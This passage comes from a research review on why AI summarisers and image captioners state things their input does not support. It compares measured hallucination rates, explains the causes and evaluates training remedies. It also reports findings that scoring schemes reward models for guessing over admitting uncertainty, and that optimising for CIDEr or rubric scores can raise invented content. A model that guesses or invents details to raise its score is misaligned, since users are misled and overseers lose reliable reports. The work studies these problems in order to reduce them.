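| Omitted | No cited page supports the claim | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues count the last three labels as unsupported, which gives 11.0% of claims. "Incorrect" roughly matches intrinsic hallucination, and "Omitted" matches extrinsic. One overview said the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but a cited page said the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. Another said tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a site that none of the cited pages mentioned.

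The true rate could be much lower than 11%. Xu and colleagues did not collect pages from social media and video sites, which made up 14% of the links. The rate would fall to 5.3% under the extreme assumption that those pages supported every contradicted or unmentioned claim in the overviews that cited them. Weather searches also inflate the rate, because Google takes live temperatures and forecasts from its own weather data, and the cited page had often changed by the time the researchers' program reached it. In the climate category, which consists largely of such searches, only 48% of claims passed.

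The weather searches also show that the model receives input beyond the cited pages. A claim missing from those pages might come from a source that Google retrieved but did not cite. The study therefore measures whether readers can confirm a claim by following the links, which is slightly different from whether the model made it up.

Errors by the judge could also make the reported rate too low. Two people re-checked 100 of Grok's labels, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. In both disagreements, Grok's label was too lenient. Agreement was high, but the check covered only 20 of almost 83,000 "Clear" labels. If even 2% of the claims that passed were unsupported, the overall rate would rise by nearly two percentage points.

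The searches were also unusual, since over half were about sport. Claims were supported more often than average in health (94.8%) and politics (93.7%). The credibility of the websites an overview cited had almost no correlation (0.045) with whether its claims matched them, so choosing better sources would probably not fix the problem of unsupported claims.

### Summaries of hospital records

Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarises patient records, across seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), their preprint covers 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters. The researchers built an automated detector that splits each summary into small units of content and checks them. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' judgments on five, and ran it on the remaining 671.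 The detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units.

The figure of about 12% is the share of clinical facts that the detector flagged, so Yesil Science goes too far in describing it as nearly one in eight being fabricated. The detector agreed with the physicians on 97% of the 295 units in the five summaries, but if about 12% of units were fabricated, a detector that flagged nothing would already agree on 88%. Assuming the five summaries are typical, the true rate would be about 9% if all the disagreements were false alarms and about 15% if they were all missed errors. Five summaries are also a very small sample for a system used in seven hospitals.

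The summaries averaged 60 units, so even at a rate of 9%, a typical summary would contain more than five unsupported statements. The tool was also inconsistent. Of 385 pairs of regenerated summaries, only 38% had the same meaning. Clinicians seem to have noticed problems. Although 98% of those surveyed found the tool easy to use, only 46% were comfortable relying on it with little checking.

### Crash videos and what viewers remembered

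Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, studied summaries of two nearly identical animated video clips in which a red car hits a pedestrian at a junction. The junction has a stop sign in one clip and a yield sign in the other. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised each clip five times, producing 20 summaries. The prompt asked for at least 300 words, with no speculation or invented facts. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes the design in detail.

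Each of the 20 summaries contained between seven and 21 mistakes. Twelve added material that was not in the video, such as extra pedestrians and vehicles, and 18 had inaccuracies that the researchers classed as non-critical. One summary stated that the pedestrian did not enter the road. Omissions, which are not hallucinations, were at least as serious, because 19 summaries never mentioned that the car hit anyone.

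Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had the lowest hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard, wrote half of these summaries. At least nine of its ten summaries left out the collision. A model's performance on text is evidently a poor predictor of its performance on video. But 20 summaries of two similar clips cannot establish a general error rate for video, and asking for 300 words about a 25-second clip may have encouraged padding.

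Sim and colleagues then tested whether a wrong summary affects what people remember. Participants watched one of the clips and returned one to two days later to read a summary and take a recognition test. The researchers made the misleading summaries by editing AI-generated ones so that people who had seen a stop sign read about a yield sign, or the reverse. The main question offered both signs as answers. Among the 328 people analyzed, 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one.

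The effect is large, but its cause is unclear from the scores. Some readers may have remembered the wrong sign, while others may have been unsure and trusted the summary. Accurate summaries also remind people of the right answer, so part of the gap may come from their improving recall rather than from false summaries harming it. Because the researchers planted the error, the experiment does not measure how much the models' own mistakes would mislead people. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026), in *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶 喬治城大學研究示警法律應用風險*, reports that telling participants that AI had written the summary made no difference, which suggests that a warning label would offer little protection.

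### Why these rates cannot be compared directly

Some studies count summaries with at least one error, while others count individual claims or sentences. Two older medical studies show how much this matters. Pimenta (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, reports a hallucination rate of 1.47%, based on 12,999 sentences that clinicians checked. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, found hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. The second figure sounds almost 30 times worse. But if each sentence has a probability p of containing a hallucination, and errors occur independently, then in a summary of n sentences:

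probability of at least one hallucination = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.0147 and n = 30, this is 36%. The two results could therefore describe systems of similar quality.

In the AI Overviews study, 11.0% of claims were unsupported, but 58% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. The formula would predict 78% for an overview with 13 claims, which is about the average. The actual figure is lower because errors cluster in some overviews and because short overviews have fewer claims that could be wrong.

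| Source | What the system summarised | Unsupported claims, units or sentences | Summaries with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Articles | not reported | 3.3% |
| Vectara, Gemini 3 Pro | Articles | not reported | 13.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | Web pages | 11.0% | 58% |
| Yesil Science | Hospital records | 11.8% | not reported |
| Pimenta | Clinical consultations | 1.5% | not reported |
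| Kornblith | Emergency visits | not reported | 42% |
| Sim and colleagues | Crash videos | not reported | at least 90% |

Even the figures in the last column do not all measure the same thing. Xu and colleagues' method counts an overview if even one of its claims fails. HHEM scores the summary as a whole, so a long one with a single wrong date might still pass. None of these rates measures how serious the errors are. In the emergency summaries, the average potential for harm was only 0.57 on a scale up to 7.

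Results for the same product can vary with the inputs. Oumi, an AI company, tested AI Overviews in early 2026 with questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The cited pages supported 67% of 4,876 claims, compared with 89% in Xu and colleagues' study. The two teams used different questions and checking methods, so we cannot tell how much each difference contributed to the gap.

Comparing results within one study avoids much of this difficulty. Oumi also compared overviews from before and after Google's move from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, using questions that both had answered. The answers became more accurate, but The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors, according to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews* (2026). Mistakes in the answer key could distort the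 accuracy figures, but they matter less for whether a linked page supports the overview.

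## Why do models write things the input does not support?

Summarisers and captioners make errors even though their input usually contains the right information. Researchers have attributed these errors to the training examples, the model's language priors, its own earlier mistakes, the length of the input, and scoring that rewards guessing. These explanations overlap, and some have much better evidence than others.

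### References with unsupported content

The likelihood loss is high whenever a model gives a low probability to something in the reference. Suppose that 40% of the references for ferry news name an island that the article doesn't mention, and that the model names one with probability p. If nothing in the article shows which references will do this, the average loss for this choice is:

loss = −0.4 log p − 0.6 log(1 − p)

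The loss is lowest at p = 0.4, where it is 0.67. A model that rarely adds an island (p = 0.01) has a loss of 1.85, almost all of it from the references that name one. Training therefore teaches the model to add an island as often as the references do. Nothing in the article indicates which island to name, so the model has to guess from what it learned elsewhere.

References like these are common. Maynez and colleagues found extrinsic content in 73% of the XSum references. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, studied dialogue datasets in which each reply is supposed to draw on a given text. More than 60% of the replies in the standard datasets were hallucinated, and models trained on them hallucinated even more. Training with the loss above should only make a model match the hallucination rate in its data. Decoding may account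 for some of the excess, because if adding a detail has a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding adds it every time.

*HalluLens* (2025), a paper that introduces a hallucination benchmark, cites evidence that fine-tuning a model on facts it did not already know can also encourage it to hallucinate. A reference summary that adds an obscure fact could have the same effect, because it trains the model to state something that neither the news article nor the model's own knowledge supports.

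Noisy references probably matter less for current chat models, which learn to summarise from much more than pairs of articles and references. *HALoGEN* (2025) examined 100 flagged statements in summaries by the more capable models it tested, and discarded the ambiguous ones. Only 17 of the errors were extrinsic, meaning that they added information missing from the source, and a small model, OLMo 7B, wrote 11 of those. Wrong names and wrong actions were common. In the XSum results, by contrast, most errors were additions. In Google's AI Overviews, however, claims missing from the cited pages still outnumbered claims that the pages contradicted.

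### Language priors

In captioning, the usual suspect is the language prior. Rohrbach and colleagues tested this by comparing captioning errors with the predictions of two simpler models. One predicted objects from the image alone. The other predicted the next word from the preceding words alone, having learned from MSCOCO captions. For a hallucinated word w in an image I, they calculated:

image consistency = P(w | I), the probability from the image model

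language consistency = 1 / R(w), where R(w) is the word's rank among the language model's predictions

One model wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a photo without a fork. The image model's top predictions were bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, which gave no support for "fork". The language model's top predictions for the caption's last word were fork, spoon and bowl. Because "fork" ranked first, its language consistency was 1.

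Depending on the captioning model, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions included a hallucinated object. For almost every model, the most common hallucinated object was a dining table, often mentioned after the words "sitting" or "top". Hallucination also increased when the test photos combined objects that had never appeared together in the training captions. The share of affected captions rose from 8.4% to 11.3% for the TopDown model and from 15.4% to 21.3% for FC, a simpler model. We would expect this increase if the models had learned which objects usually go together.

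To find out what made the difference, Rohrbach and colleagues removed parts of TopDown one at a time. The full version hallucinated in 10.8% of captions in this experiment. Without attention, the mechanism that focuses on particular regions of the image, it hallucinated in 14.2%. When they also removed the map of what was where in the image, leaving only an overall summary of its content, the rate rose to 25.7%. Errors resembled the language model's predictions in the versions that hallucinated more, and the image model's in those that hallucinated less. FC's errors also went from language-like to image-like during training, which suggests that captioners learn to write fluently before they learn to use the picture.

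The consistency scores only show what the errors resemble. The removal experiment is better evidence of a cause, and it suggests that models rely on their prior when the visual information is poor. A prior strong enough to override a clear view of the scene would be a different problem and may need a different remedy.

Studies of newer vision-language models look for the cause inside the network. *AdaIAT* (2026) reports that models attend to the image up to about 1.5 times as much when they name a real object as when they name a hallucinated one. *FADE* (2026) measured how far each part of a model pushed it towards the correct answer. The attention layers pushed towards it on average, by 1.2 when the model answered correctly and 0.8 when it answered wrongly. The gap was much larger for the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In layers 16 to 22, they contributed +8.4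 when the model answered correctly and −3.5 when it answered wrongly.

*FADE* concludes that language priors in these layers override what attention has gathered from the image. But there were only ten wrong answers, and some part of the model had to push towards each one for the model to give it. The measurement shows where this happened but can't distinguish a language prior from a mistake in processing the visual information, which could occur in the same layers.

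Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, tested the language-prior explanation for colours, materials and states. They asked three small open models questions such as whether a jacket is leather, and analysed 10,791 cases in which the right answer was "no". Each model answered once with the photo and once with a plain grey image, which leaves only the language prior. In both cases they recorded a score:

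score = logit("yes") − logit("no")

The grey-image score had a correlation of only 0.07 to 0.18 with the models' errors, while the score with the real photo had a correlation of at least 0.75. Zhang and colleagues present the higher correlation as evidence that errors come from the visual signal. The weak grey-image correlation is more informative, because the higher one follows almost by definition. The model outputs "yes" whenever the score with the photo is positive, and that score also includes any influence of the prior.

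The models tended to give more false "yes" answers for colours they had favoured with the grey image, with a correlation of 0.42 across colour words, but the correlation for materials was 0.03. They often mistook other materials for rubber, paper or leather, even though the prior did not favour those words. These results come from yes-or-no questions rather than captions, but they suggest that language priors explain invented objects better than wrong materials.

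Priors can also override written input. According to *HalluLens*, when a source contradicts a well-known fact, a model may state the fact even when instructed to follow the source. The model that corrected the founding date of Google made this kind of error.

### Earlier mistakes in the same text

During likelihood training, a model predicts each token of the reference from the human-written tokens before it. When it generates text, it predicts from its own earlier tokens, which may include mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A model that has only continued correct text may rely too heavily on what it has just written.

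In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained German-to-English translation models on medical texts and tested them on medical texts, IT texts, legal texts, the Koran and film subtitles. Native German speakers counted a translation as hallucinated if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. They found hallucinations in 1–2% of the medical translations and 33–35% of the other translations.

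One verse in a German version of the Koran tells the listener not to heed those who deny the truth. The model translated it into English as "Do not drive or use machines." The first two words fit the German, and the rest is a standard warning from a medicine leaflet.

Wang and Sennrich then examined the probabilities behind such errors by comparing correct translations of the non-medical texts with unrelated medical sentences of the same length. The model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only for the first few tokens. After that, the two were about equally probable, so a translation that had started badly incurred no further penalty. With medical sources, the correct translation had a much larger advantage at the start, and hallucinations rarely began.

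If exposure bias contributes to these errors, training a model on its own outputs should reduce them. Wang and Sennrich used minimum risk training, which samples several translations ỹ of a source x from the model and minimises their expected error:

risk = Σ P(ỹ | x) Δ(ỹ, y), with the sum running over the sampled translations.

Here Δ is the difference from the reference y, based on word overlap. Minimum risk training reduced hallucination on the non-medical texts from 33% to 26% in one set-up and from 35% to 29% in another. It changes what the model is rewarded for, so the drop may not come entirely from reducing exposure bias. The unfamiliar subject matter had a much larger effect.

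Searching more widely for a probable translation increased hallucination. The better of the two original models hallucinated in 27% of non-medical translations with a beam size of 1 (greedy decoding) and in 39% with a beam size of 50. A wide beam keeps more bad openings, and some of them lead to the translation with the highest total probability. After minimum risk training, the increase was smaller, from 24% to 32%. The effect depends on the task, since Rohrbach and colleagues found that a beam size of 5 generally reduced hallucination in captioning models trained on likelihood.

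Captions show signs of the same problem. Hallucinated objects appeared on average at the sixth word of a nine-word caption. Rohrbach and colleagues also ran a version of TopDown that could not name absent objects, and compared its captions with the originals. After a hallucinated word, the following words differed 47.3% of the time. For example, a hallucinated cat led to a hallucinated chair, and a hallucinated dog to a frisbee. The percentage is weak evidence, because replacing any word is likely to change what follows.

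Long descriptions give a model more of its own text to build on. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) altered the image or the preceding text and found that hallucinations then appeared earlier in the response. It concludes that length is only part of the explanation, because models depend on their earlier text and also add things that make an account more complete and coherent. That fits the rise in LLaVA's hallucinations when Li and colleagues asked for longer descriptions.

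Many chat models now also learn from their own outputs through reinforcement learning. This should reduce the mismatch between training and use, though a model can still build on its own earlier mistakes.

### Neglected parts of long inputs

Language models tend to make less use of information in the middle of a long input. When a model writes about that part, it may make up what it missed. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) looked for this in summaries by GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and other models. Most inputs were five documents or five sections of one paper.

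Wan and colleagues measured faithfulness separately from coverage, because a summary might say little about the middle documents without saying anything false about them. They scored each summary sentence against every document and kept the highest score, assuming this was the document the sentence described. On four of the six datasets, most models were more faithful to the first and last documents than to those in between. Some models were mainly more faithful to documents at the beginning, and on the longest inputs Gemini 1.5 Pro was most faithful to those in the middle.

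They also reordered the documents for GPT-4o, placing those most relevant to the reference summary at the beginning, middle or end. If position matters, faithfulness scores should be lowest when those documents are in the middle.

| Dataset | Relevant documents first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
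| MultiNews (news articles) | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience (short scientific texts) | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay (100 documents) | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The middle scored lowest on only two of the five datasets, and on ArXiv and PubMed it scored slightly higher than the other positions. Wan and colleagues write that summaries were generally most faithful in the original order or with the relevant documents first, but no dataset had its highest score in that first column. The large difference for SummHay suggests that GPT-4o concentrated on the end of very long inputs.

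Another weakness is the detector, MiniCheck, whose balanced accuracy on human-labelled long summaries averaged only 63%. Wan and colleagues avoided giving GPT-4o the whole input to judge, partly because its accuracy changed by up to 7.8 percentage points with the order of the documents. Position clearly affects some summaries, but the evidence for a general weakness in the middle is mixed and comes from models now two years old. Vectara found more recently that hallucination rates tend to rise with article length, but this does not show which part of the article is responsible.

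Obvious fixes did not work well. Asking GPT-4o to focus on the middle documents helped on two datasets, but on PubMed its summaries were most faithful to the middle documents when it was asked to focus on the top ones. Summarising each document separately and merging the results made summaries less faithful than the ordinary prompt did, and so did updating a single summary one document at a time.

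### Scoring that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general explanation, with one argument about pretraining and another about how developers score models afterwards. The paper is mostly about factual questions that the model must answer without a source, such as a person's birthday.

The pretraining argument starts from an easier task, telling valid responses from errors. Any language model can do this after a fashion, by accepting the responses to which it gives a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues test such a classifier on an equal mix of valid responses and random errors, and prove that:

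error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − V/E − δ

V/E is the ratio of valid responses to possible errors, which is tiny for a question with hundreds of wrong answers. δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training data, and pretraining tends to make it small. A model that can't recognise errors will therefore produce them, even if its training data had none. For facts that follow no pattern, the hallucination rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of them wrong.

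Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but most tests give it no reason to. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, guessing can only help. Suppose instead that an error costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect:

score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so answering is worthwhile only above that level of confidence. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering. With no penalty, it would gain 0.6. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2 by mistake.)

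Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested how this kind of scoring affects a simple remedy, in which a model answers a question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. In all four leading models tested on SimpleQA, the remedy reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, since some of the discarded answers were right. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, while its score with a 1-point penalty for errors rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

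A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject a method that makes the model more reliable. The experiment does not show that accuracy scores caused the hallucinations. To test that, someone would have to train the same model with and without a penalty.

Only part of this theory applies when the answer is in the input. The ferry item states how long the service will stop, so it makes no difference how often that fact appeared in the training data. Rarity still matters when the model adds a fact the article leaves out, such as an island or a first name. The general inequality also holds, because a model that cannot distinguish supported summaries from unsupported ones will write some unsupported ones, but it no longer predicts a rate. Kalai and colleagues attribute misread inputs to limitations of the model. For example, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3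 answered 2 or 3, partly because it processes the word in chunks rather than letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model spelled the word out and counted correctly.

The argument about guessing applies whenever the input is unclear, as with a blurred photo or a search that finds no definite answer. But a model writing a summary can leave out a doubtful detail without saying it is unsure, and whether this lowers its score depends on the metric. CHAIR favours leaving the detail out, whereas word-overlap scores reward details that match the reference and may penalise a false one only slightly.

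The captioning model TopDown hallucinated more when Rohrbach and colleagues trained it with a reward for high CIDEr scores. The same training had mixed results in four other models.

| Model | CIDEr, before and after | Captions with a hallucinated object, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 → 93.0 | 17.7% → 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 → 103.9 | 15.4% → 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 → 106.7 | 10.8% → 12.2% |
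| TopDown | 107.6 → 117.2 | 8.4% → 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 → 120.6 | 8.3% → 10.4% |

CIDEr rose for all five models, but the three that hallucinated least to begin with hallucinated more afterward. The other two did not, so a flawed score doesn't always increase hallucination. Another captioner learned to write captions that a second network could not distinguish from human ones. Its CIDEr fell from 100.4 to 79.3, and the share of its captions with hallucinated objects fell from 10.7% to 8.2%.

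Medical AI may now have the same problem. Evaluators often grade a model's answers against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) finds that clinically relevant hallucinations can leave the rubric score unchanged, much as CIDEr did not penalize the bench. Some researchers already use rubrics as a reward in training, so a model could learn to cover every point on the list while inventing other details.

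### Matching remedies to causes

If the references contain unsupported details, developers can clean the training data or change the loss so that the model need not reproduce every token. To reduce exposure bias, they can train the model on its own outputs, which preference training also does when its pairs come from the model. To discourage guessing, the reward has to penalise an unsupported detail more than an omission. Decoding can also help by avoiding words the model is uncertain about.

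Subtracting a language prior during decoding only helps if the prior favours the wrong answer. Suppose a photo contains no leather, but a model's score for "leather" is +1 with the photo and −0.5 with a grey image. Subtracting the grey-image score gives +1.5, which makes the wrong "yes" even more likely. Zhang and colleagues found priors at or below zero for the worst material words. Extra training of the model's visual processing reduced false "yes" answers on six such words from 38.1% to 23.9% in one model. For colours, correcting answers with the grey-image score reduced false "yes" answers by 11 to 17 percentage points, but that model then missed more of the colours that were present.

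Neglected passages are harder to deal with, since changes to prompts and procedure achieved little. Post-editing is an alternative because it does not depend on the cause of an error, but it needs a detector that can find the relevant passage in a long source, which MiniCheck's results show is difficult.

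## Can better training data and loss functions prevent it?

Many reference texts contain details that aren't in the input, because people wrote them for readers, not to train models. Developers can remove or rewrite those references, make the loss less sensitive to them, or train the model to tell good summaries from bad ones. Lamba and colleagues call such changes prevention, since they come before the model writes anything. Repairing the references has produced the largest improvements so far. Changes to the loss have usually helped less, and some had almost no effect when other researchers retested them.

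### Removing unsupported references

*Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* (2023) found that 20 of 50 human-written chart summaries contained information that the chart did not show. A model trained on such summaries also included such information in 18 of 50 summaries.

The simplest remedy is to filter out references containing any name, number or date that is missing from the input. How much data remains depends on the dataset and the exact rule. Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, cite a filter that kept 99% of CNN/DailyMail but only 66% of XSum. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, used a filter that kept 65% of CNN/DailyMail and 54% of XSum. Their filter kept only 245 of 3,568 examples from Cochrane, a collection of medical abstracts with expert-written summaries.

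Flores and Cohan also tried removing only the offending sentences from each reference. They fine-tuned BART on each version of five datasets and counted the outputs that mentioned a name, number, date or medical condition missing from the source.

| Dataset | All data | Sentences removed | Whole examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical summaries) | 69.3% | 42.1% | 37.1% |
| MedEasi (simplified medical text) | 35.7% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
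| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 17.0% | 12.8% | 22.3% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 68.1% | 32.0% | 66.7% |
| XSum | 76.9% | 70.0% | 69.3% |

On CNN/DailyMail, removing sentences worked far better than removing examples and kept 99% of the examples. On XSum, filtering removed nearly half the data for a small improvement, and on ASSET the stricter filter made results worse.

Even the good results call for caution, because the same rule cleaned the training data and scored the outputs. QuestEval, a separate question-answering measure, hardly changed on CNN/DailyMail (0.592 before removing sentences, 0.591 after) and fell from 0.546 to 0.470 on Cochrane. This version of QuestEval also uses the references, so it may penalise a model for leaving out unsupported details that the references contain. But the models may also have learned to mention fewer names without becoming much more faithful in other ways.

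### Rewriting them instead

Filtering is a poor option when most of the data is noisy. Adams and colleagues worked with hospital records, using the doctor's account of each stay as the reference and the earlier notes as the source. By their test, 59% of the reference sentences were unsupported. They rewrote those sentences automatically:

1. A program matches each reference sentence to a few source sentences. It counts the sentence as supported if the source contains all its medical terms and the meaning is close enough.
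2. A language model corrupts the supported sentences by swapping medical terms and replacing words.
3. A second model learns to restore the original sentence from the corrupted one and the source.
4. This second model then rewrites each unsupported sentence in ten ways, and the program keeps the version with the best score.

One reference sentence said that a patient with a cough had received Robitussin and codeine, but the matching notes mentioned neither drug. The rewrite kept the cough, removed both drugs and added that she was on BiPAP, a form of breathing support mentioned in the notes.

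Adams and colleagues then trained the same summariser on different versions of the references. "Coverage" here is the share of the reference's supported medical terms that appear in the summary. All figures are percentages.

| References used for training | Unsupported terms in summaries | Sentences the source entails | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8 | 48.4 | 48.2 |
| Poorly supported references removed | 18.4 | 61.6 | 46.9 |
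| Unsupported sentences replaced with source sentences | 5.4 | 78.6 | 52.4 |
| Unsupported sentences rewritten, staying close to the source | 3.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Unsupported sentences rewritten more freely | 5.6 | 76.3 | 57.1 |

Rewriting cut unsupported terms by about 90% and also improved coverage. The first column probably overstates the benefit, because the same check for medical terms was used to choose which sentences to rewrite, but scores from a separate entailment model also showed a large improvement.

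A clinician who rated ten summaries from each of three systems saw less difference between rewriting and filtering. On a five-point scale for consistency with the notes, the system trained on the original references scored 1.5, compared with 3.2 for filtering and 3.5 for the freer rewriting. Rewriting scored lowest for coherence, at 2.7 compared with 3.5 for the original. Adams and colleagues suspect this is because their method changes each sentence independently of the rest of the summary.

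Larger models need fewer training examples, which makes it practical to clean the data by hand. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) took 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients. Two medical students marked everything that the hospital notes did not support, and the researchers removed or replaced it. Much of the unsupported information was probably true, since doctors know things about their patients that are not in the notes.

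They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on the 100 originals or on the 100 cleaned versions. For GPT-4, they put five examples in the prompt instead. The medical students then counted errors in 20 new summaries from each set-up.

| Model and examples | Hallucinations per summary | Missing key facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2, 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4, 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 |
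| GPT-4, 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Cleaning helped both models without making them leave out more. The size of the effect is uncertain because each row covers only 20 summaries and they varied widely. The last row is the most relevant to current models. GPT-4 did about as well with no examples as with clean ones, so clean examples mainly avoided the harm that noisy ones did.

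### Loss truncation

Cleaning a dataset requires deciding what counts as unsupported. Loss truncation avoids that decision by using the model's own loss to find bad references. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, point out that the likelihood loss of a reference goes to infinity as its probability approaches zero, so a few strange references can have a large influence on training.

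Suppose five references have losses of 1.2, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0 and 7.6, and the last one names an island that the article never mentions. The average loss is 2.8, and more than half of it comes from that one reference. A loss of 7.6 means the model gives the reference a probability of about 0.0005. Raising this tenfold, to 0.5%, would reduce the total loss by 2.3, while making any one of the other references certain would reduce it by at most 2.0. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards naming the island. Dropping the 20% of references with the highest losses removes the island reference and lowers the average to 1.6.

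The model first trains on all the data, because early losses are a poor guide to which references are bad. During this stage it also learns fluent writing from the noisy examples. The training program then records recent losses and skips any example whose loss is above the cut-off.

To check whether high losses indicate bad references, Kang and Hashimoto read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a news dataset. Of these, 35% included facts missing from the article text. One headline said that Microsoft was releasing software on "Thursday", but the text did not give the day. The headlines with unsupported facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest, and made up more than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40.

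Kang and Hashimoto also give a theoretical guarantee. Let TV be the total variation distance between the model's outputs and human references, which is 0 if nobody could tell them apart and 1 if anyone always could. If training drops a fraction c of the data, then:

TV² ≤ ½ KL + 2c + c²

KL measures how badly the model fits the remaining references, so the dropped ones can no longer make the right-hand side infinite. But TV cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee is only informative when c is below about 0.41. Kang and Hashimoto used c = 0.6 in their main experiment. If 35% of headlines were bad, at least two-fifths of the 60% they dropped must have been good.

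A high loss only means that the model gave a reference a low probability. A headline that correctly reports an unusual event may have as high a loss as one with an invented fact, and dropping the correct headline removes the kind of example that teaches a model to report unusual events. Dropping high-loss examples also misses unsupported details that are easy to guess, such as Juncker's job title, because their loss is low.

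Crowd workers rated how much of each headline the article supported. Loss truncation scored 3.79, compared with 3.51 for the ordinary model with beam search and 3.63 for the human headlines. However, the loss truncation system also sampled many headlines and chose one from the tenth with the lowest loss, so the test does not separate the effect of truncation from the effect of this selection.

Later results were mixed. On MedEasi, Flores and Cohan found that truncation reduced the share of outputs with unsupported details from 35.7% to 4.6%, which was better than either of their filters. On XSum, it only reduced the share from 76.9% to 72.6%. After one round of training on XSum, the average loss was 0.049 for references with unsupported details and 0.043 for the others, so no cut-off could separate them. On Adams and colleagues' hospital records, truncation only reduced unsupported terms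 from 36.8% to 36.3%.

Flores and Cohan tried to improve truncation by ranking examples only by the loss on names, numbers and similar details. On Cochrane, this reduced the share of outputs with unsupported details to 20.6%, half the rate with ordinary truncation. But overlap with the references fell from 37.6 to 21.8, and on XSum the change made truncation slightly less effective.

### Labelling the noise

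Another approach keeps every training example but labels each one by how noisy it is. *Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) does this with WikiBio, a dataset in which each input is a table of facts about a person and each reference is a sentence from a biography. About 62% of the references contain information that isn't in the table. Filippova gave each example a noise score, divided the scores into five levels and added a tag for the level to the input. After training, every new input gets the tag for the cleanest level.

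The simpler of the two noise scores is based on word overlap:

noise = 1 − (distinct reference words that are also in the input / all distinct reference words)

For the invented ferry item, the faithful summary "The Craignure ferry will stop for three days for engine repairs" scores 0.20, because "stop" and "repairs" are not in the item. The summary that adds the Isle of Mull scores 0.38. The score ranks the two summaries correctly, but it also penalises paraphrases.

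The other score uses two language models, only one of which is given the input. It counts a word when the model with the input predicts a different word and gives the actual word a lower probability than the model without the input does. For example, if a table lists someone as a writer but gives no nationality, the model with the table predicts "writer" after "is a". If the next word in the text is "French", that model gives it a lower probability than the other model does, which suggests that "French" did not come from the table.

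People rated 200 outputs from each system. Coverage is the average number of table cells that a sentence expressed.

| Training | Faithful | Fluent | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 51% | 90% | 4.5 |
| Tags from word overlap | 76% | 93% | 4.3 |
| Tags from the two language models | 66% | 96% | 4.5 |

With the second kind of tag, the model became more faithful without conveying less. Training on only the cleanest fifth of the data gave much worse results, evidently because the model had still learned something useful from the noisy examples. On an automatic measure that checks outputs against both the table and the reference, recall fell from 42.0 to 37.7 while precision barely rose.

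Control codes did not transfer well to the hospital records, where they reduced unsupported terms only from 36.8% to 36.5%. One possible reason is that a single tag does not identify which words are unsupported. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021) argues that noise arises in individual words and that labels for whole examples are too coarse.

### Learning from corrupted summaries

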